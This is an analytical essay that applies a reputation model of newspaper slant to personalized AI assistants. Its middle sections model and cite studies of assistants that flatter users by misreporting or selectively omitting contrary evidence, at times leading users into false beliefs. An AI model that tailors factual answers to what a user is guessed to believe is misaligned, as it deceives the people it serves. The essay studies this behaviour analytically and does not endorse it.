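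The assumption about payoffs has little effect on the pull. If the source's income rose with reputation in some other way, D would become a gap in income, but the factor (2w − 1) would stay the same. The assumption of equal conviction matters more. Suppose that 60 percent of readers think the claim 60 percent likely, while the other 40 percent are more certain and think it only 25 percent likely. The gap D is about 0.026 for a reader in the first group and 0.072 for one in the second. The larger group's pull is 0.6 × 0.026, or about 0.016, and the smaller group's is 0.4 × 0.072, or about 0.029, so the source would lean towards the minority. It could also do so if the minority's subscriptions were worth more to it.

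The formula also suggests that the honest equilibrium with two outlets is fragile without feedback. If one outlet drew a few readers of one camp away from its rival, perhaps because of a popular columnist, it would begin to slant slightly towards that camp. The rival, left with a majority from the other camp, would begin to slant the opposite way. Each camp would then do better with the outlet that leaned towards it, and the market would gradually split by camp. Even modest feedback prevents this. With a 10 percent chance that the truth comes out, an outlet in the running example stays honest until one camp makes up about 64 percent of its readers.

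### Newspapers and their readers

How much this restrains a real newspaper depends on who buys it. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite Albert Gunther's 1992 analysis of a national survey, in which only 2 percent of Americans had political views "very distant" from those of their main newspaper. This could mean that newspapers follow their readers, that readers choose newspapers they agree with, or that most newspapers are moderate. If readers choose newspapers they agree with, many audiences will be less mixed than the surrounding population.

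In a larger study, *What Drives Media Slant*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) measured how closely slant follows local politics. They compared the language of 433 American daily newspapers, which accounted for 74 percent of national daily circulation, with speeches in Congress in 2005. They looked for phrases that one party used much more than the other. Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. A newspaper got a more right-wing score if its news pages used more of the Republicans' phrases.

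Newspapers in more Republican areas wrote more like Republicans. Where George W. Bush's 2004 vote share was 10 percentage points higher, the local paper's score for Republican-sounding language was 0.015 higher, or roughly a third of a standard deviation. The relationship held among newspapers with the same owner, and also when Gentzkow and Shapiro used church attendance to predict local politics, to guard against the possibility that the newspapers had shaped their readers' views.

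Readers' politics explained about 20 percent of the variation in measured slant. Owners explained about 4 percent, an estimate not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 20 percent figure probably understates readers' influence, because Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that about 63 percent of the variation in measured slant is measurement error. If that error is unrelated to local politics, readers account for around half of the real differences in slant between newspapers.

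The study also found that newspapers had a commercial reason to match their readers' politics. Within the same local market, right-wing newspapers sold relatively better in postal districts where more political donations went to Republicans. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that a newspaper would lose about 18 percent of its variable profit by moving one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant, although the margin of error is wide. The average newspaper was already close to its most profitable slant.

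These results fit the idea that a newspaper leans towards whichever camp is larger among its potential readers, and leans further as that camp grows. They don't show that reputation is the reason, since the same pattern would appear if readers simply enjoyed reading views they agree with. They also can't show whether a newspaper in an evenly divided city is honest, because the scores only compare newspapers with politicians and with one another. A score in the middle of that scale doesn't mean that a newspaper reports the evidence accurately.

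Ballot propositions allow a different comparison, because newspapers, parties and interest groups all recommend a vote and citizens then decide directly. *The Balanced US Press* (Puglisi and Snyder, 2015) found that American newspapers are on average almost exactly at the position of the median voter in their state. Individual newspapers varied considerably, though less than interest groups did. VoxEU's summary, *Fair and balanced after all*, adds that newspapers are also more moderate than political parties. A business that sells to all sides of a divided public might well take more moderate positions than a party that needs only its own supporters. But the average could also come from newspapers that lean towards readers on opposite sides and balance each other out, and recommending what the median voter wants is also a way of pleasing an audience.

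### Splitting the edition

A publisher whose readers disagree can avoid the restraint by printing more than one version. CNN did something similar as its foreign audience grew. In the 1991 Gulf War, it broadcast one feed to the whole world, largely from an American point of view. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it had several overseas networks with programming for regional audiences and advertisers. Flint, Goldsmith and Kahn described the differences in *CNN Gives U.S., World Viewers Pictures That Are Often Different*, a Wall Street Journal article from April 2003. As a crowd in Baghdad prepared to pull down a statue of Saddam Hussein, CNN International filled a quarter of the screen with wounded Iraqis in a hospital, while the American channel showed only the street. Viewers abroad saw little about the rescue of the American prisoner Jessica Lynch, which captivated viewers in the United States.

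Chris Cramer, the president of CNN International's networks, said the differences reflected practical and commercial needs and were not political. He told Flint and colleagues that Americans abroad made up 1.5 percent of his audience and that the rest wanted news relevant to their lives. Some of the differences fit that explanation, since a viewer in Jakarta has less reason to care about one rescued American soldier. The choice between the hospital and the street is harder to explain by relevance alone, because it affected what viewers concluded about the same event. Even so, CNN International mostly ran a single feed for all its regions during the war, so viewers who disagreed about much else still saw the same version.

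The Sun went further before the British general election of 7 May 2015. Its UK edition told readers to vote Conservative and "stop the SNP [Scottish National Party] running the country". Its Scottish edition endorsed the SNP and pictured the party's leader, Nicola Sturgeon, as Princess Leia from Star Wars. Rupert Murdoch's News UK owned both papers. A spokesman told the BBC's *Election 2015* (2015) that the editions had "two very distinct audiences", and that nobody would expect the Scottish Sun to support England at football. The Scottish edition's political editor, Andrew Nicoll, denied that the decision was commercial, but said that the people of Scotland seemed to have chosen the SNP and that his paper was "going with them".

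An endorsement is a recommendation, not a report of fact, so the reputation model applies to it only loosely, but the Sun's sales can still illustrate the effect of splitting an edition. According to Press Gazette, the paper sold about 1.86 million copies a day that March, about 224,000 of them (12 percent) in Scotland. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the Scottish readers leaned one way and all the others leaned the opposite way with equal conviction. The net pull on a single edition would then have been about three-quarters of the pull from a unanimous audience (0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76). Splitting the edition would make only a modest difference to the majority, whose paper would have leaned their way anyway, but the Scottish readers would get a paper that leaned towards them instead of against them.

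A publisher takes a risk when its outlets contradict each other. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that if one owner's outlets share a reputation and the same readers see them all, a later report will always confirm an earlier one, because a contradiction would prove that the owner is not a high-quality source. The Sun's two editions could contradict each other with less risk because they sold in different places, although the BBC showed their front pages side by side, so anyone could compare them.

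Separate versions also cost money. CNN International often used its own presenters in London and Kuwait, and the Scottish Sun had staff in Scotland to write and produce it. A publisher will pay for this only when an audience is large enough, and every edition still has readers who disagree. A Labour voter in Glasgow and an SNP voter in Dundee who bought the Scottish Sun got the same front page. A mixed audience restrains slant only when its readers disagree and the publisher cannot profitably separate them.

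## What changes when each user gets a separate answer

An assistant could give the Labour voter in Glasgow and the SNP voter in Dundee different answers to the same question, at almost no extra cost and without either seeing the other's answer. Gentzkow and Shapiro wrote before such products existed, and no source in their model can do this. The per-user results and figures below extend their model and are not their findings. As in the running example so far, each user leans 70 percent one way, a normal source's evidence is right 80 percent of the time, and users think there is a 20 percent chance that the source is high-quality.

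### One decision per user

In the published model, the source's payoff is the sum of f(λᵢ) over its readers, where λᵢ is reader i's opinion of the source after the report and f is any increasing function. A newspaper has to choose one report for all its readers, so it weighs those it will please against those it will disappoint. When each user sees only their own answer, each term depends on that answer alone. The source can then maximize the sum by choosing each answer as if that user were its only reader.

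Suppose two users have opposite priors about a claim, both expect honesty, and there is no feedback. Any common report pleases one and disappoints the other, which gives the source an average reputation of 0.192. With separate answers, the source can affirm the claim to the user who favours it and deny it to the user who doubts it. Its reputation is then 0.220 with both, even though they disagree as much as before.

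When each user gets a separate answer, only feedback deters slant. Suppose a source has no view of its own and its payoff equals its reputation. If it knows which camp the user belongs to, it will be honest only if the chance of feedback is at least 28 percent. If it gave everyone the same report, it would need only a 7 percent chance for an audience split 60 to 40, and any chance above zero for an evenly split one.

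This argument assumes that the answer one user gets doesn't affect another user's opinion of the source. That would be false if friends compared their answers or a journalist published two of them side by side.

### How well the system knows its user

An assistant usually has to guess which camp a user belongs to. Let q be the probability that it guesses correctly. If it tells the user what that camp believes, it gains D, the 0.055 difference between agreeing with a user and contradicting her, with probability q. It loses D with probability 1 − q. The pull towards the guessed camp is therefore

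qD − (1 − q)D = (2q − 1)D.

This is the formula for a newspaper's pull towards its majority, with the majority's share of the audience replaced by the system's certainty about one user. A system that is right about the user 60 percent of the time needs a 7 percent chance of feedback to stay honest, the same as a newspaper with a 60 percent majority. At 90 percent, the pull is 0.044 and honesty needs a 24 percent chance of feedback. The pull is zero when the system has no information about the user.

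Anything that improves the guess therefore strengthens the incentive to slant. Grok placed the outspoken users in Timoneda's scripts almost perfectly, which suggests that q is close to one for people who talk like that. Stored memories could also bring q close to one for people who reveal little in any one conversation. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with long-term memory, gives a similar reason for its design, that access to a user's profile or memories can amplify sycophancy. In the reputation model, this would happen even if the assistant's taste for agreement did not increase, because better information about the user makes flattery more accurate.

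A personalized assistant has the same incentive as a newspaper to slant toward its audience's views, and ending that incentive takes the same amount of feedback. When there is less feedback than that, the amount of slant differs. A newspaper's readers know which way it leans and can allow for it, but a user may know that an assistant tailors its answers without knowing which views it thinks she holds. If it guesses wrong, its slant contradicts her, so she won't suspect it of flattery. Users therefore become suspicious more slowly, and the assistant can slant more often before it stops benefiting from agreeing with them.

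When nobody can check the reports, a personalized assistant slants much more than a newspaper. If 80 percent of a newspaper's readers share a view, it would misreport 12 percent of the evidence against that view. An assistant that guesses each user's view correctly 80 percent of the time would misreport 44 percent of the evidence against the view it guessed. At 70 percent accuracy, it would misreport all such evidence, although a 13 percent chance of feedback would then be enough to prevent this. A rough guess gives the assistant only a weak reason to slant, but it also makes the slant hard for users to recognize.

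### Who gets worse answers

Suppose the system knows each user's camp, there is no feedback, and both users understand what it is doing. It then treats each user as a lone newspaper treats a like-minded audience, and misreports evidence against that user's side 21 percent of the time. The evidence always goes against exactly one of the two users, and the other gets an honest answer. A normal source therefore gives the two users opposite answers 21 percent of the time, even though it has the same evidence for both.

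If the claim is as likely to be true as false, a normal source's answers are then right 73.7 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent under an honest common report. A user who favours the claim gets a correct answer 84 percent of the time when it is true, slightly more often than under an honest report, but only 63 percent of the time when it is false.

She would put the accuracy of a normal source higher, at 78 percent, because she thinks the claim is probably true. The user in the other camp would also say 78 percent, because he thinks the claim is probably false. Each underestimates the damage to their own answers and would judge the other's answers much worse, at about 69 percent accuracy.

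Users without a strong view can gain from separate answers. Someone who thinks the claim is 50 percent likely gives the source no reason to slant its answer either way, so it answers her honestly if there is any chance of feedback. If she had to read a newspaper written for people who lean 70 percent one way, and nobody could check it, she would get the same slant as they do, and a normal source's reports would be 73.7 percent accurate.

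Separate answers also remove the protection that users get from one another's checking. Suppose everyone in an audience favours the claim, but 30 percent always learn the truth later and 70 percent never do. A newspaper that prints the same story for everyone faces an average feedback chance of 30 percent, just enough to keep it honest, so the readers who check protect the rest. An assistant that could tell the groups apart would be honest with the people who check and would misreport 21 percent of contrary evidence to the people who don't.

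### Speaking in public and in private

Economists have studied public and private statements in other settings, and some of their results resemble the one for assistants. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) modelled a speaker who knows which of two possibilities is true and makes a claim about it to two listeners. Nobody can verify the claim, and the speaker faces no direct penalty for lying. Each listener then chooses an action based on the claim. The speaker may want to tell one listener the truth when the first possibility holds and the other listener the truth when the second holds.

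An invented example shows how this can make a public statement more credible than a private one. Suppose a speaker knows which of two claims is true. If the first is true, the speaker gains 3 when a liberal audience acts on the truth and loses 1 when a conservative audience does. If the second is true, the speaker gains 3 from the conservatives and loses 1 from the liberals. In private, the speaker would lie to the conservatives in the first case and to the liberals in the second, so neither group would believe a private claim. In public, both groups hear the same words, and honesty brings a net gain of 2 in either case. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and offer a politician with liberal and conservative constituents as a possible example.

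They also found the reverse case, subversion, in which a speaker would be honest with one audience in private but can't be believed in public because the other audience gives him too strong a reason to lie. The undecided reader of a partisan newspaper is in a similar position. Public speech helps when, in each situation, the speaker's reasons to be honest with one audience outweigh his temptation to lie to the other. Those reasons may come from the same audience in both situations, which Farrell and Gibbons call one-sided discipline, or from a different audience in each, as in the invented example.

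Farrell and Gibbons deliberately left out reputation. Bar-Isaac and Deb (2013) focus on it in *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters*, the closest published parallel to the extension. In one of their examples, a manager answers to a finance director and a marketing director with opposed preferences, and takes two actions in every period. In one version both directors see both actions, and in the other each director sees only one.

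When both directors see everything, concern for reputation can lead the manager to choose a compromise that both value to some extent, which leaves the manager better off than without that concern. When each director sees only one action, the manager is tempted to cater to whichever director is watching. The directors expect this, and each pays less because the manager may be serving the other. Concern for reputation then never helps the manager and can hurt, so the manager would prefer that both directors see everything.

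Their manager builds a reputation for being suited to one kind of work, not for accuracy, so the results can't confirm any figure in the running example. But they show that separate observation can make a reputation harm the person who has it instead of helping. A company with an assistant might face the same problem. Without feedback, users who know that a source tailors its answers expect to be right 82 percent of the time if they follow it, while a common report to two equal camps would give them 84 percent, so they should be willing to pay more for the common report. The company can't collect that premium merely by promising not to tailor, because a user who sees only her own answer can't tell whether it has kept the promise.

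Whether a speaker can prove his statements also matters. *Lobbying with two audiences* compares public and private communication when the speaker can certify what he says. Mutual discipline then disappears, so full honesty is possible in private whenever it is possible in public, and it can be possible in private even when it isn't in public. If users could verify the evidence behind an answer as easily as they read it, the case for a common report would be much weaker. They can come close to this when the evidence is a link to an official unemployment figure, but not when the answer is a judgement about what fifty conflicting studies show.

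### Users who know and users who assume honesty

The 21 percent figure assumes that users discount tailored answers correctly. Many may instead assume that an assistant reports what it finds. A normal source that knows these users' camp keeps benefiting from agreeing with them, so it will always tell them what they already believe as long as the chance of feedback is below 28 percent.

The table compares the two kinds of user when the source knows their camp. The accuracy figures are for a normal source and a claim as likely to be true as false.

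| Chance of feedback | Contrary evidence misreported, aware users | Accuracy, aware users | Contrary evidence misreported, trusting users | Accuracy, trusting users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21% | 73.7% | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 14% | 75.7% | 100% | 50% |
| 20% | 7% | 78.0% | 100% | 50% |
| 30% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 80% |

More feedback steadily reduces slant for aware users, but it makes no difference for trusting users until it reaches the threshold, when the slant disappears at once. An increase from 5 to 20 percent in the share of claims that users later see settled would not help trusting users, who need help most.

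Trusting users also come to think better of a source that flatters them, because they take each confirmation as a small sign of quality. Suppose such a user thinks the source has a 20 percent chance of being high-quality and that each of ten unrelated claims is 70 percent likely to be true. If the source agrees with her on all ten and she gets no feedback, she would raise her estimate that it is high-quality to 46 percent. She would also come to think each claim at least 92 percent likely, though the answers gave her no evidence about them. A warier user might notice that ten agreements out of ten is strange, since even a perfect source would agree with her on all ten such claims less than 3 percent of the time.

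In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated users who can learn from such a pattern. Each user starts undecided between a true and a false belief and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In every round, she states an opinion and the chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic one says whatever best supports her stated opinion, whether or not it is true. The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, ran 10,000 conversations for each setting, and counted how many users became at least 99 percent sure of the false belief.

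Users who assumed that the chatbot was impartial became convinced of a falsehood significantly more often than they would have with an impartial chatbot, even when only one response in ten was sycophantic. When every response was sycophantic, half of these users became convinced. Other users knew that the chatbot might flatter them and estimated how often it did so as they went along. Far fewer of them came to believe the falsehood, but the number was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 percent of responses were sycophantic. Above 50 percent, they tended to detect the flattery and stop learning from the chatbot altogether.

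Restricting the chatbot to true statements also helped, but didn't solve the problem, because it could still choose which truths to mention. Selective truths harmed aware users more than fabrications did, and Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is because selection is harder to detect. They also cite transcripts from two real users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, which show that both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but still became more deeply convinced of false beliefs.

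Chandra and colleagues simulate a chatbot that flatters at a fixed rate, so they show how a given amount of flattery affects beliefs. In the reputation model, a source slants less when users are suspicious, which offers a reason for the amount of slant. In both models, users' awareness reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a similar conclusion about trusting users and then tested people. In their model, a user states a hypothesis and the assistant supplies examples drawn from that hypothesis instead of from the world. Since users state hypotheses in proportion to how much they believe them, the examples match what users as a group already expected, and the group's average belief doesn't change. But a single user who keeps receiving examples of one hypothesis grows more certain of it. This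 happens even if she has no wish to be right, as long as she mistakenly assumes that the examples are a fair sample.

Their experiment used a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and two more sequences supplied by an AI agent, and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. When the agent showed random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 percent of participants found the rule. When the agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with its default behavior, 5.9 percent did, and when the agent was instructed to confirm each participant's guess, 8.4 percent did. The default agent raised people's confidence about as much as the confirming one.

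The experiment supports the idea that examples confirming people's guesses leave them confident but no better informed, but it can't show that agreement was the whole cause. Only 14.1 percent of participants found the rule when an agent deliberately offered sequences contradicting each guess, and the difference from the confirming agent's result could be due to chance. Random examples may have helped mainly because they were varied. Participants had no stake in the answer, and Batista and Griffiths did not vary what participants believed about how the agent chose its examples.

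### Asking someone else, or asking again

A suspicious user can look for a second opinion. In their Proposition 3, Gentzkow and Shapiro let one outlet break a story, after which independent rivals learn the truth and publish their own reports. A reader may read one of these follow-ups or none, and the more rivals there are, the more likely she is to find one worth her time. If m is the chance that the truth comes out anyway and φ is the chance that she reads a follow-up, her total chance of feedback is

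m + (1 − m)φ.

With enough rivals, the chance that a user checks with one becomes high enough to end slant. In the running example, if one claim in ten gets settled whether or not she checks, a source that knows her camp will be honest with her once the chance that she checks with an independent rival reaches about one in five.

The rivals care only about their own reputations. They already know the truth, and they report it honestly because a false report could only expose them if the truth came out. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that a rival might also want to damage the first outlet. It might then lie if readers couldn't verify its claims. If it could prove them at some expense, the same motive would help readers, because the rival would spend money to expose the first outlet's mistakes but not to confirm its correct reports.

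Another assistant is a less reliable check than these rivals, because its evidence may be imperfect and it may tailor its answer to the same user. Two honest normal sources with independent evidence would both affirm a false claim 4 percent of the time. If both slanted towards a user who favoured the claim, at the 21 percent rate, both would affirm it about 14 percent of the time. Assistants that learned from similar text may also share mistakes, which would make their agreement even weaker evidence.

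*Media market structure and confirmatory news* (Panova, 2026) shows that competition can increase the pressure on news outlets to confirm what people already believe. In its model, people can follow one outlet or two, and they follow both when the two seem equally competent. An outlet that reports unwelcome news can then keep its audience if its rival reports the same, which makes honesty easier when people hold fairly firm beliefs. But if the outlets disagree and the truth stays hidden, people keep the outlet that confirmed their view and drop the other. When beliefs are weak, a single outlet would be honest even if the truth stayed hidden, because people would still want its next report after an unwelcome one. With a rival available, they can switch instead. By this reasoning, competition between AI assistants helps people who regularly consult several, and can hurt people who are choosing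 one to keep. Panova cites data on Italian daily newspapers in which the average share of a paper's readers who read no other daily ranged from 25 to 62 percent.

In Proposition 4, the outlets share an owner and a reputation, and they confirm one another because a contradiction would expose the owner as normal. The later outlets repeat whatever the first one said, true or not, so ten outlets provide no more feedback than one, and the slant is the same. Gentzkow and Shapiro add that the result depends on all the outlets having the same quality.

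Asking the same assistant twice is much like reading two newspapers with one owner. If the assistant remembers its first answer, it has an incentive to repeat it. If it doesn't, its second answer may still rest on the same evidence and the same guess about the user. In the version of the model where slant hides only weak contrary evidence, both answers would omit the same evidence. A repeated answer is therefore poor evidence that the first was right. A contradiction is more informative because at least one of the answers must be wrong.

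### How far the model reaches

The comparison so far has mostly been with newspapers whose readers disagree. Where each camp already has its own newspaper, separate answers don't strengthen the incentive to slant, because the full D already applies to every reader, as it does to every user of an assistant that knows their camp. How much an assistant adds to slant therefore depends on what it replaces. The incentive grows if the user used to read a local newspaper with a mixed audience, but stays about the same if they watched only a channel for their own camp.

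Even within one camp, though, separate answers can change who gets a slanted one. Suppose half of a newspaper's readers think the claim is 60 percent likely and the other half think it is 75 percent likely. If the chance of feedback is 30 percent, the newspaper would be honest with all of them, but an assistant would slant its answers to the more convinced half. If the chance is 20 percent, the newspaper would slant its reporting for everyone, but the assistant would be honest with the less convinced half.

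The model also allows only two answers, yes and no, whereas real assistants express degrees of support. *Pander Score* (2026) defines pandering as support for a factual claim that varies with the view the user seems to hold, apart from the effect of any new evidence the user has supplied. By that definition, an assistant can pander by telling one user that the evidence "strongly suggests" something and another that it "may suggest" it. The reputation argument still predicts the direction of such a shift, but its size can't be derived from the 21 percent figure.

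Gentzkow and Shapiro's model also leaves out the option of refusing to answer. They mention in a footnote that a source that knows it is normal might prefer to stay silent, because then it can't be proved wrong. They add that if high-quality sources always reported what they knew, silence would suggest poor quality. An assistant that declines political questions from all users might avoid that suspicion, because users could attribute its silence to company policy.

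A system may also move towards a user's view because it has learned something from her. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy, starts from the premise that a user's opinion can be evidence, which a rational system should take into account. If someone who has lived beside a river for forty years says that it floods every spring, an assistant should probably become more confident that it does. In the reputation model, the source can use a user's belief to infer what she wants to hear, but not to learn about the world. Applying that model to users who know something the system doesn't would mean treating learning as flattery.

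Finally, the source in the model has no scruples. Journalists have professional standards, and OpenAI's written policy tells its AI models not to change a factual answer to suit the user. Suppose that such a norm reduces the source's benefit from misreporting by 0.02, on the same scale as its reputation. Without any feedback, this would keep a newspaper honest until one camp made up about 68 percent of its readers. It would not keep an assistant honest if the assistant knew its user's camp, because the incentive to slant is then 0.055, but it would cut the misreporting of contrary evidence to aware users from 21 to 14 percent. A norm worth more than 0.055 would end the slant. The model doesn't measure how strong the norms at AI companies are, so its figures describe the incentive to slant answers, not how often companies do it.

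## Other models of personalized news and their different predictions

In the reputation model, a source has a reason to agree with each user separately. That prediction depends on assumptions about what the source wants and what users know about its methods. Other models change one or both assumptions, and some predict that personalized news will contradict its readers or serve them better than a common version would.

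### News for voters with little attention

In *The Politics of Personalized News Aggregation*, Hu, Li and Segal (2023) model a company that condenses political news for voters who find it tiring to read. Two candidates, L and R, stand at equal distances to the left and right of centre, and each is equally likely to be the fitter for office. A voter weighs fitness against her preference for one candidate's policies. The company earns advertising money from her attention, so it wants her to absorb as much news as she is willing to. She knows how the company selects its news, and reads it only if it improves her vote enough to justify the effort.

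The company gives each reader only a recommendation to vote for L or R, because further detail would tire her without changing her vote. She always strictly prefers to follow the recommendation, because she wouldn't bother to read it if she were going to vote the same way regardless.

A company that must broadcast one version of the news to everyone recommends each candidate half the time, with equal force. Personalized news for partisans is skewed. A right-wing voter would choose the right-wing candidate, R, without any news, so news is useful to her only if it sometimes persuades her to vote for the left-wing candidate, L. Persuading her takes strong evidence, which is tiring to absorb, so such news has to be rare. Hu and colleagues call it an "occasional big surprise". The rest of the time, the news recommends R and changes her beliefs only moderately, which they call "own-party bias".

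The following example uses the model to show the size of these effects, though its numbers are not the authors' own. Suppose there are equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing voters. Choosing the fitter candidate is worth 1 to each voter, and partisans value their own side's policies at an extra 0.2. The effort of reading is 0.6 times the variance of the beliefs that the news produces, which is one of the measures of effort the model allows. Broadcast news then leaves every reader 75 percent sure that the candidate it recommends is the fitter one. Personalized news recommends R to right-wing voters 66 percent of the time, which raises their confidence that he is the fitter candidate from 50 to 72 percent. When it recommends L, their confidence in R falls to 8 percent.

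The skewed news is also more accurate. It recommends the fitter candidate 79 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the broadcast, which has to be less informative to keep partisans on both sides reading. But if the two camps' news is independent given which candidate is fitter, left-wing and right-wing voters get conflicting recommendations 39 percent of the time.

Personalization also affects how far apart the candidates' positions can be. A candidate who cares only about winning would normally move towards the centre, but in this model a small move wins no voters, because readers strictly prefer to follow their recommendations. R gains only if he moves far enough to win over voters who have just had bad news about him. With a broadcast, everyone gets the bad news together, so he needs a majority, which means winning the centrists. With independent personalized news, voters may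 be divided, and any group can decide the election unless centrists are a majority. The group that is easiest to win over then limits how far apart the positions can be.

Right-wing voters like R's policies, but bad news about him is so unexpected and damning to them that no change of policy can offset it. Left-wing voters routinely hear bad news about R and only partly believe it, but they dislike his policies. In the example, where partisans' ideal policies lie 0.1 from the centre, left-wing voters are the easiest to win over. Each candidate can take positions up to 0.53 from the centre, compared with 0.50 when everyone receives the same broadcast. If partisans' ideal policies were only 0.05 from the centre, personalization would lower the limit from 0.72 to 0.68. Hu and colleagues similarly find in their own calculations that personalization is most likely to increase polarization when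 following the news takes a lot of effort and partisans have strong preferences.

Competition between news companies reduces polarization in this model. A monopolist gives voters more information than competing companies do, and more than voters would choose for themselves. The extra information makes voters surer of a candidate's failings and harder to win back. A more partisan electorate can also bring the candidates closer together, because they then have to worry about losing voters outside the centre.

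The company in this model reports accurately but filters evidence by a rule its readers know, and they interpret the result correctly. The slant comes from the effort of reading, so it would remain even if every reader knew that the company was honest and later learned the truth. A user who asks an assistant for a very short summary of a long dispute faces a similar constraint.

### A platform that wants clicks

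In *Breaking echo chambers with personalized news*, Wu (2022) predicts the opposite for a platform such as Google News, which gathers other publishers' articles and earns money when people click on them. The platform shows a user one headline, and she has to spend time on the article to find out who wrote it and how strong its evidence is.

In Wu's example, the user wants to vote for the more competent of two parties and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it is the left-leaning one. Half of news sources are biased to the left and half to the right. Each source always praises its own side when that side is more competent. When the other side is more competent, the source praises that side only a quarter of the time. Praise for the left from a right-biased source is therefore conclusive evidence that the left is more competent, while the same praise from a left-biased source is only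 weak evidence.

A headline that praises the left can't change this user's vote. If the article comes from a left-biased source, she will still think the left is probably better, and if it comes from a right-biased source, she will be certain of it. She votes left either way and makes the correct choice 80 percent of the time, the same as if she hadn't clicked.

A headline that praises the right leads to a right-biased source 96 percent of the time, and she then stays with the left. The other 4 percent of the time, it leads to a left-biased source that reports the right is better, so she switches her vote and is certain to be correct. Clicking on this headline therefore raises her chance of voting correctly from 80 to 84 percent. (Wu's text prints slightly different probabilities for the sources, but the ones here follow from the example's assumptions and give the same 80 and 84 percent.)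 If reading is worth the effort to her only when it raises that chance by more than two percentage points, she will click only on the headline that contradicts her, so the platform shows her that one.

If the same user chose a platform for how often it revealed the truth, she would prefer one with friendly headlines, because a friendly headline has a 16 percent chance of leading to a conclusive article and an unfriendly one only 4 percent. Wu identifies this as the intuition behind Gentzkow and Shapiro's result. When the user decides what to click on, she makes the opposite choice because she cares about whether an article could change her vote. Wu compares her to a health-conscious person who skips an article about the benefits of exercise because she already believes in them.

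The timing of her choice also matters. If she must subscribe to one source before seeing any headlines, she will vote correctly 85 percent of the time with a left-biased source and 80 percent with a right-biased one. Only the left-biased source can give her conclusive news that she is wrong. Wu cites a laboratory experiment by Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2021) in which many participants correctly chose a like-minded source in this situation, and those who scored high on cognitive tests did so more often.

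If the platform can't personalize, it shows everyone the headline that contradicts the larger camp. The smaller camp then sees headlines that agree with it and learns less from them, so personalization helps the smaller camp and harms no one. The prediction requires that the most persuasive unfriendly articles move a user further against her view than the least persuasive friendly ones. It also fails if she enjoys agreement enough. In the example, a pleasure worth more than 0.04 would make her prefer the friendly headline.

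Wu's paper and the one by Hu and colleagues both cite a study of online reading by Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) in support of their models. Wu cites its finding that about 18 percent of the political news people reached through aggregators opposed their own side, against about 2.5 percent when they went directly to a news site. Hu and colleagues cite its finding that aggregators strengthened people's bias towards their own party. The two findings are compatible, and a substantial minority of opposing articles fits both models, because partisans in Hu and colleagues' model also get some opposing news. It would be stronger evidence against Wu's model if a platform that knew its users' views still showed them mostly friendly headlines, although a strong taste for agreement could explain that too.

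Wu's model rarely fits an AI assistant. Someone who has asked a question will probably read the answer whichever way it leans, and someone who pays a monthly fee has chosen a source rather than a particular article. The model fits better when an assistant sends a notification or suggests a question to start a conversation.

Concern for reputation can also push a speaker to contradict what people believe. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models a judge trying to tell experts from quacks. In this model, a quack who speaks alone may slant away from what the judge already believes. When two speakers compete, the pressure to agree with the judge returns if the judge chooses at random whenever they seem equally good. Whether concern for reputation leads speakers to confirm people's beliefs therefore depends partly on how people choose between sources they find equally credible.

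### Readers who disagree and enjoy agreement

Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed. Suppose that readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, with an average of 0, and that readers dislike slant and disagreement equally. A publisher with a single newspaper then reports a figure halfway between the truth and the average belief. If the true figure is 0, it reports 0, and if the true figure is 0.4, it reports 0.2. When beliefs are too far apart, the publisher earns more by giving up some readers than by serving everyone.

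Two rival newspapers aim at −1.5 and 1.5, beyond even their most extreme readers. If the true figure is 0, they report −0.75 and 0.75. They stay this far apart because a paper that moved towards the centre would win some of its rival's readers, but the two papers would become more alike and both would have to charge less. Mullainathan and Shleifer note that one owner with two newspapers would cater to both camps without overshooting, because the papers wouldn't have to compete on price.

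An assistant that tailors its answers is like this single owner with a separate newspaper for each reader. Mullainathan and Shleifer don't consider that case, but their formula gives the result. The assistant would tailor each answer to the user's own belief, so with a true figure of 0, a user whose belief is 1 would get a report of 0.5. The average size of the slant across users would be 0.25, which is more than with one common newspaper but much less than with two rival ones. If two companies competed for each user separately, both in slant and in price, each user would be like an audience with a single belief. Competition could then lower the price without changing the slant.

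A reader who buys both newspapers can often undo their slant. Mullainathan and Shleifer treat a story as a list of favourable and unfavourable facts, and each newspaper leaves some of them out. When the papers slant in opposite directions, one prints what the other omits, so a reader who compares them gets the full list. Their example is the Lewinsky affair, in which the left-wing press collected details that excused President Clinton and the right-wing press collected ones that incriminated him.

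The method works only if both newspapers start from the same facts and slant in opposite directions. If the true figure were 2, the papers in the example would report 0.25 and 1.75. Both would leave out favourable facts, and someone who had read the less slanted paper would learn nothing more from the other. A user of a tailored assistant usually can't see the answer written for somebody who disagrees with them.

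### Public and private talk

Farrell and Gibbons compare what a speaker can credibly claim in private and in public. A listener will believe a private claim only if, in every situation, the speaker gains from her knowing the truth. For a public claim, only his total gain from all listeners has to be positive. A speaker who would be honest with each of two listeners in private will therefore also be honest with them together, because the sum of two positive gains is positive.

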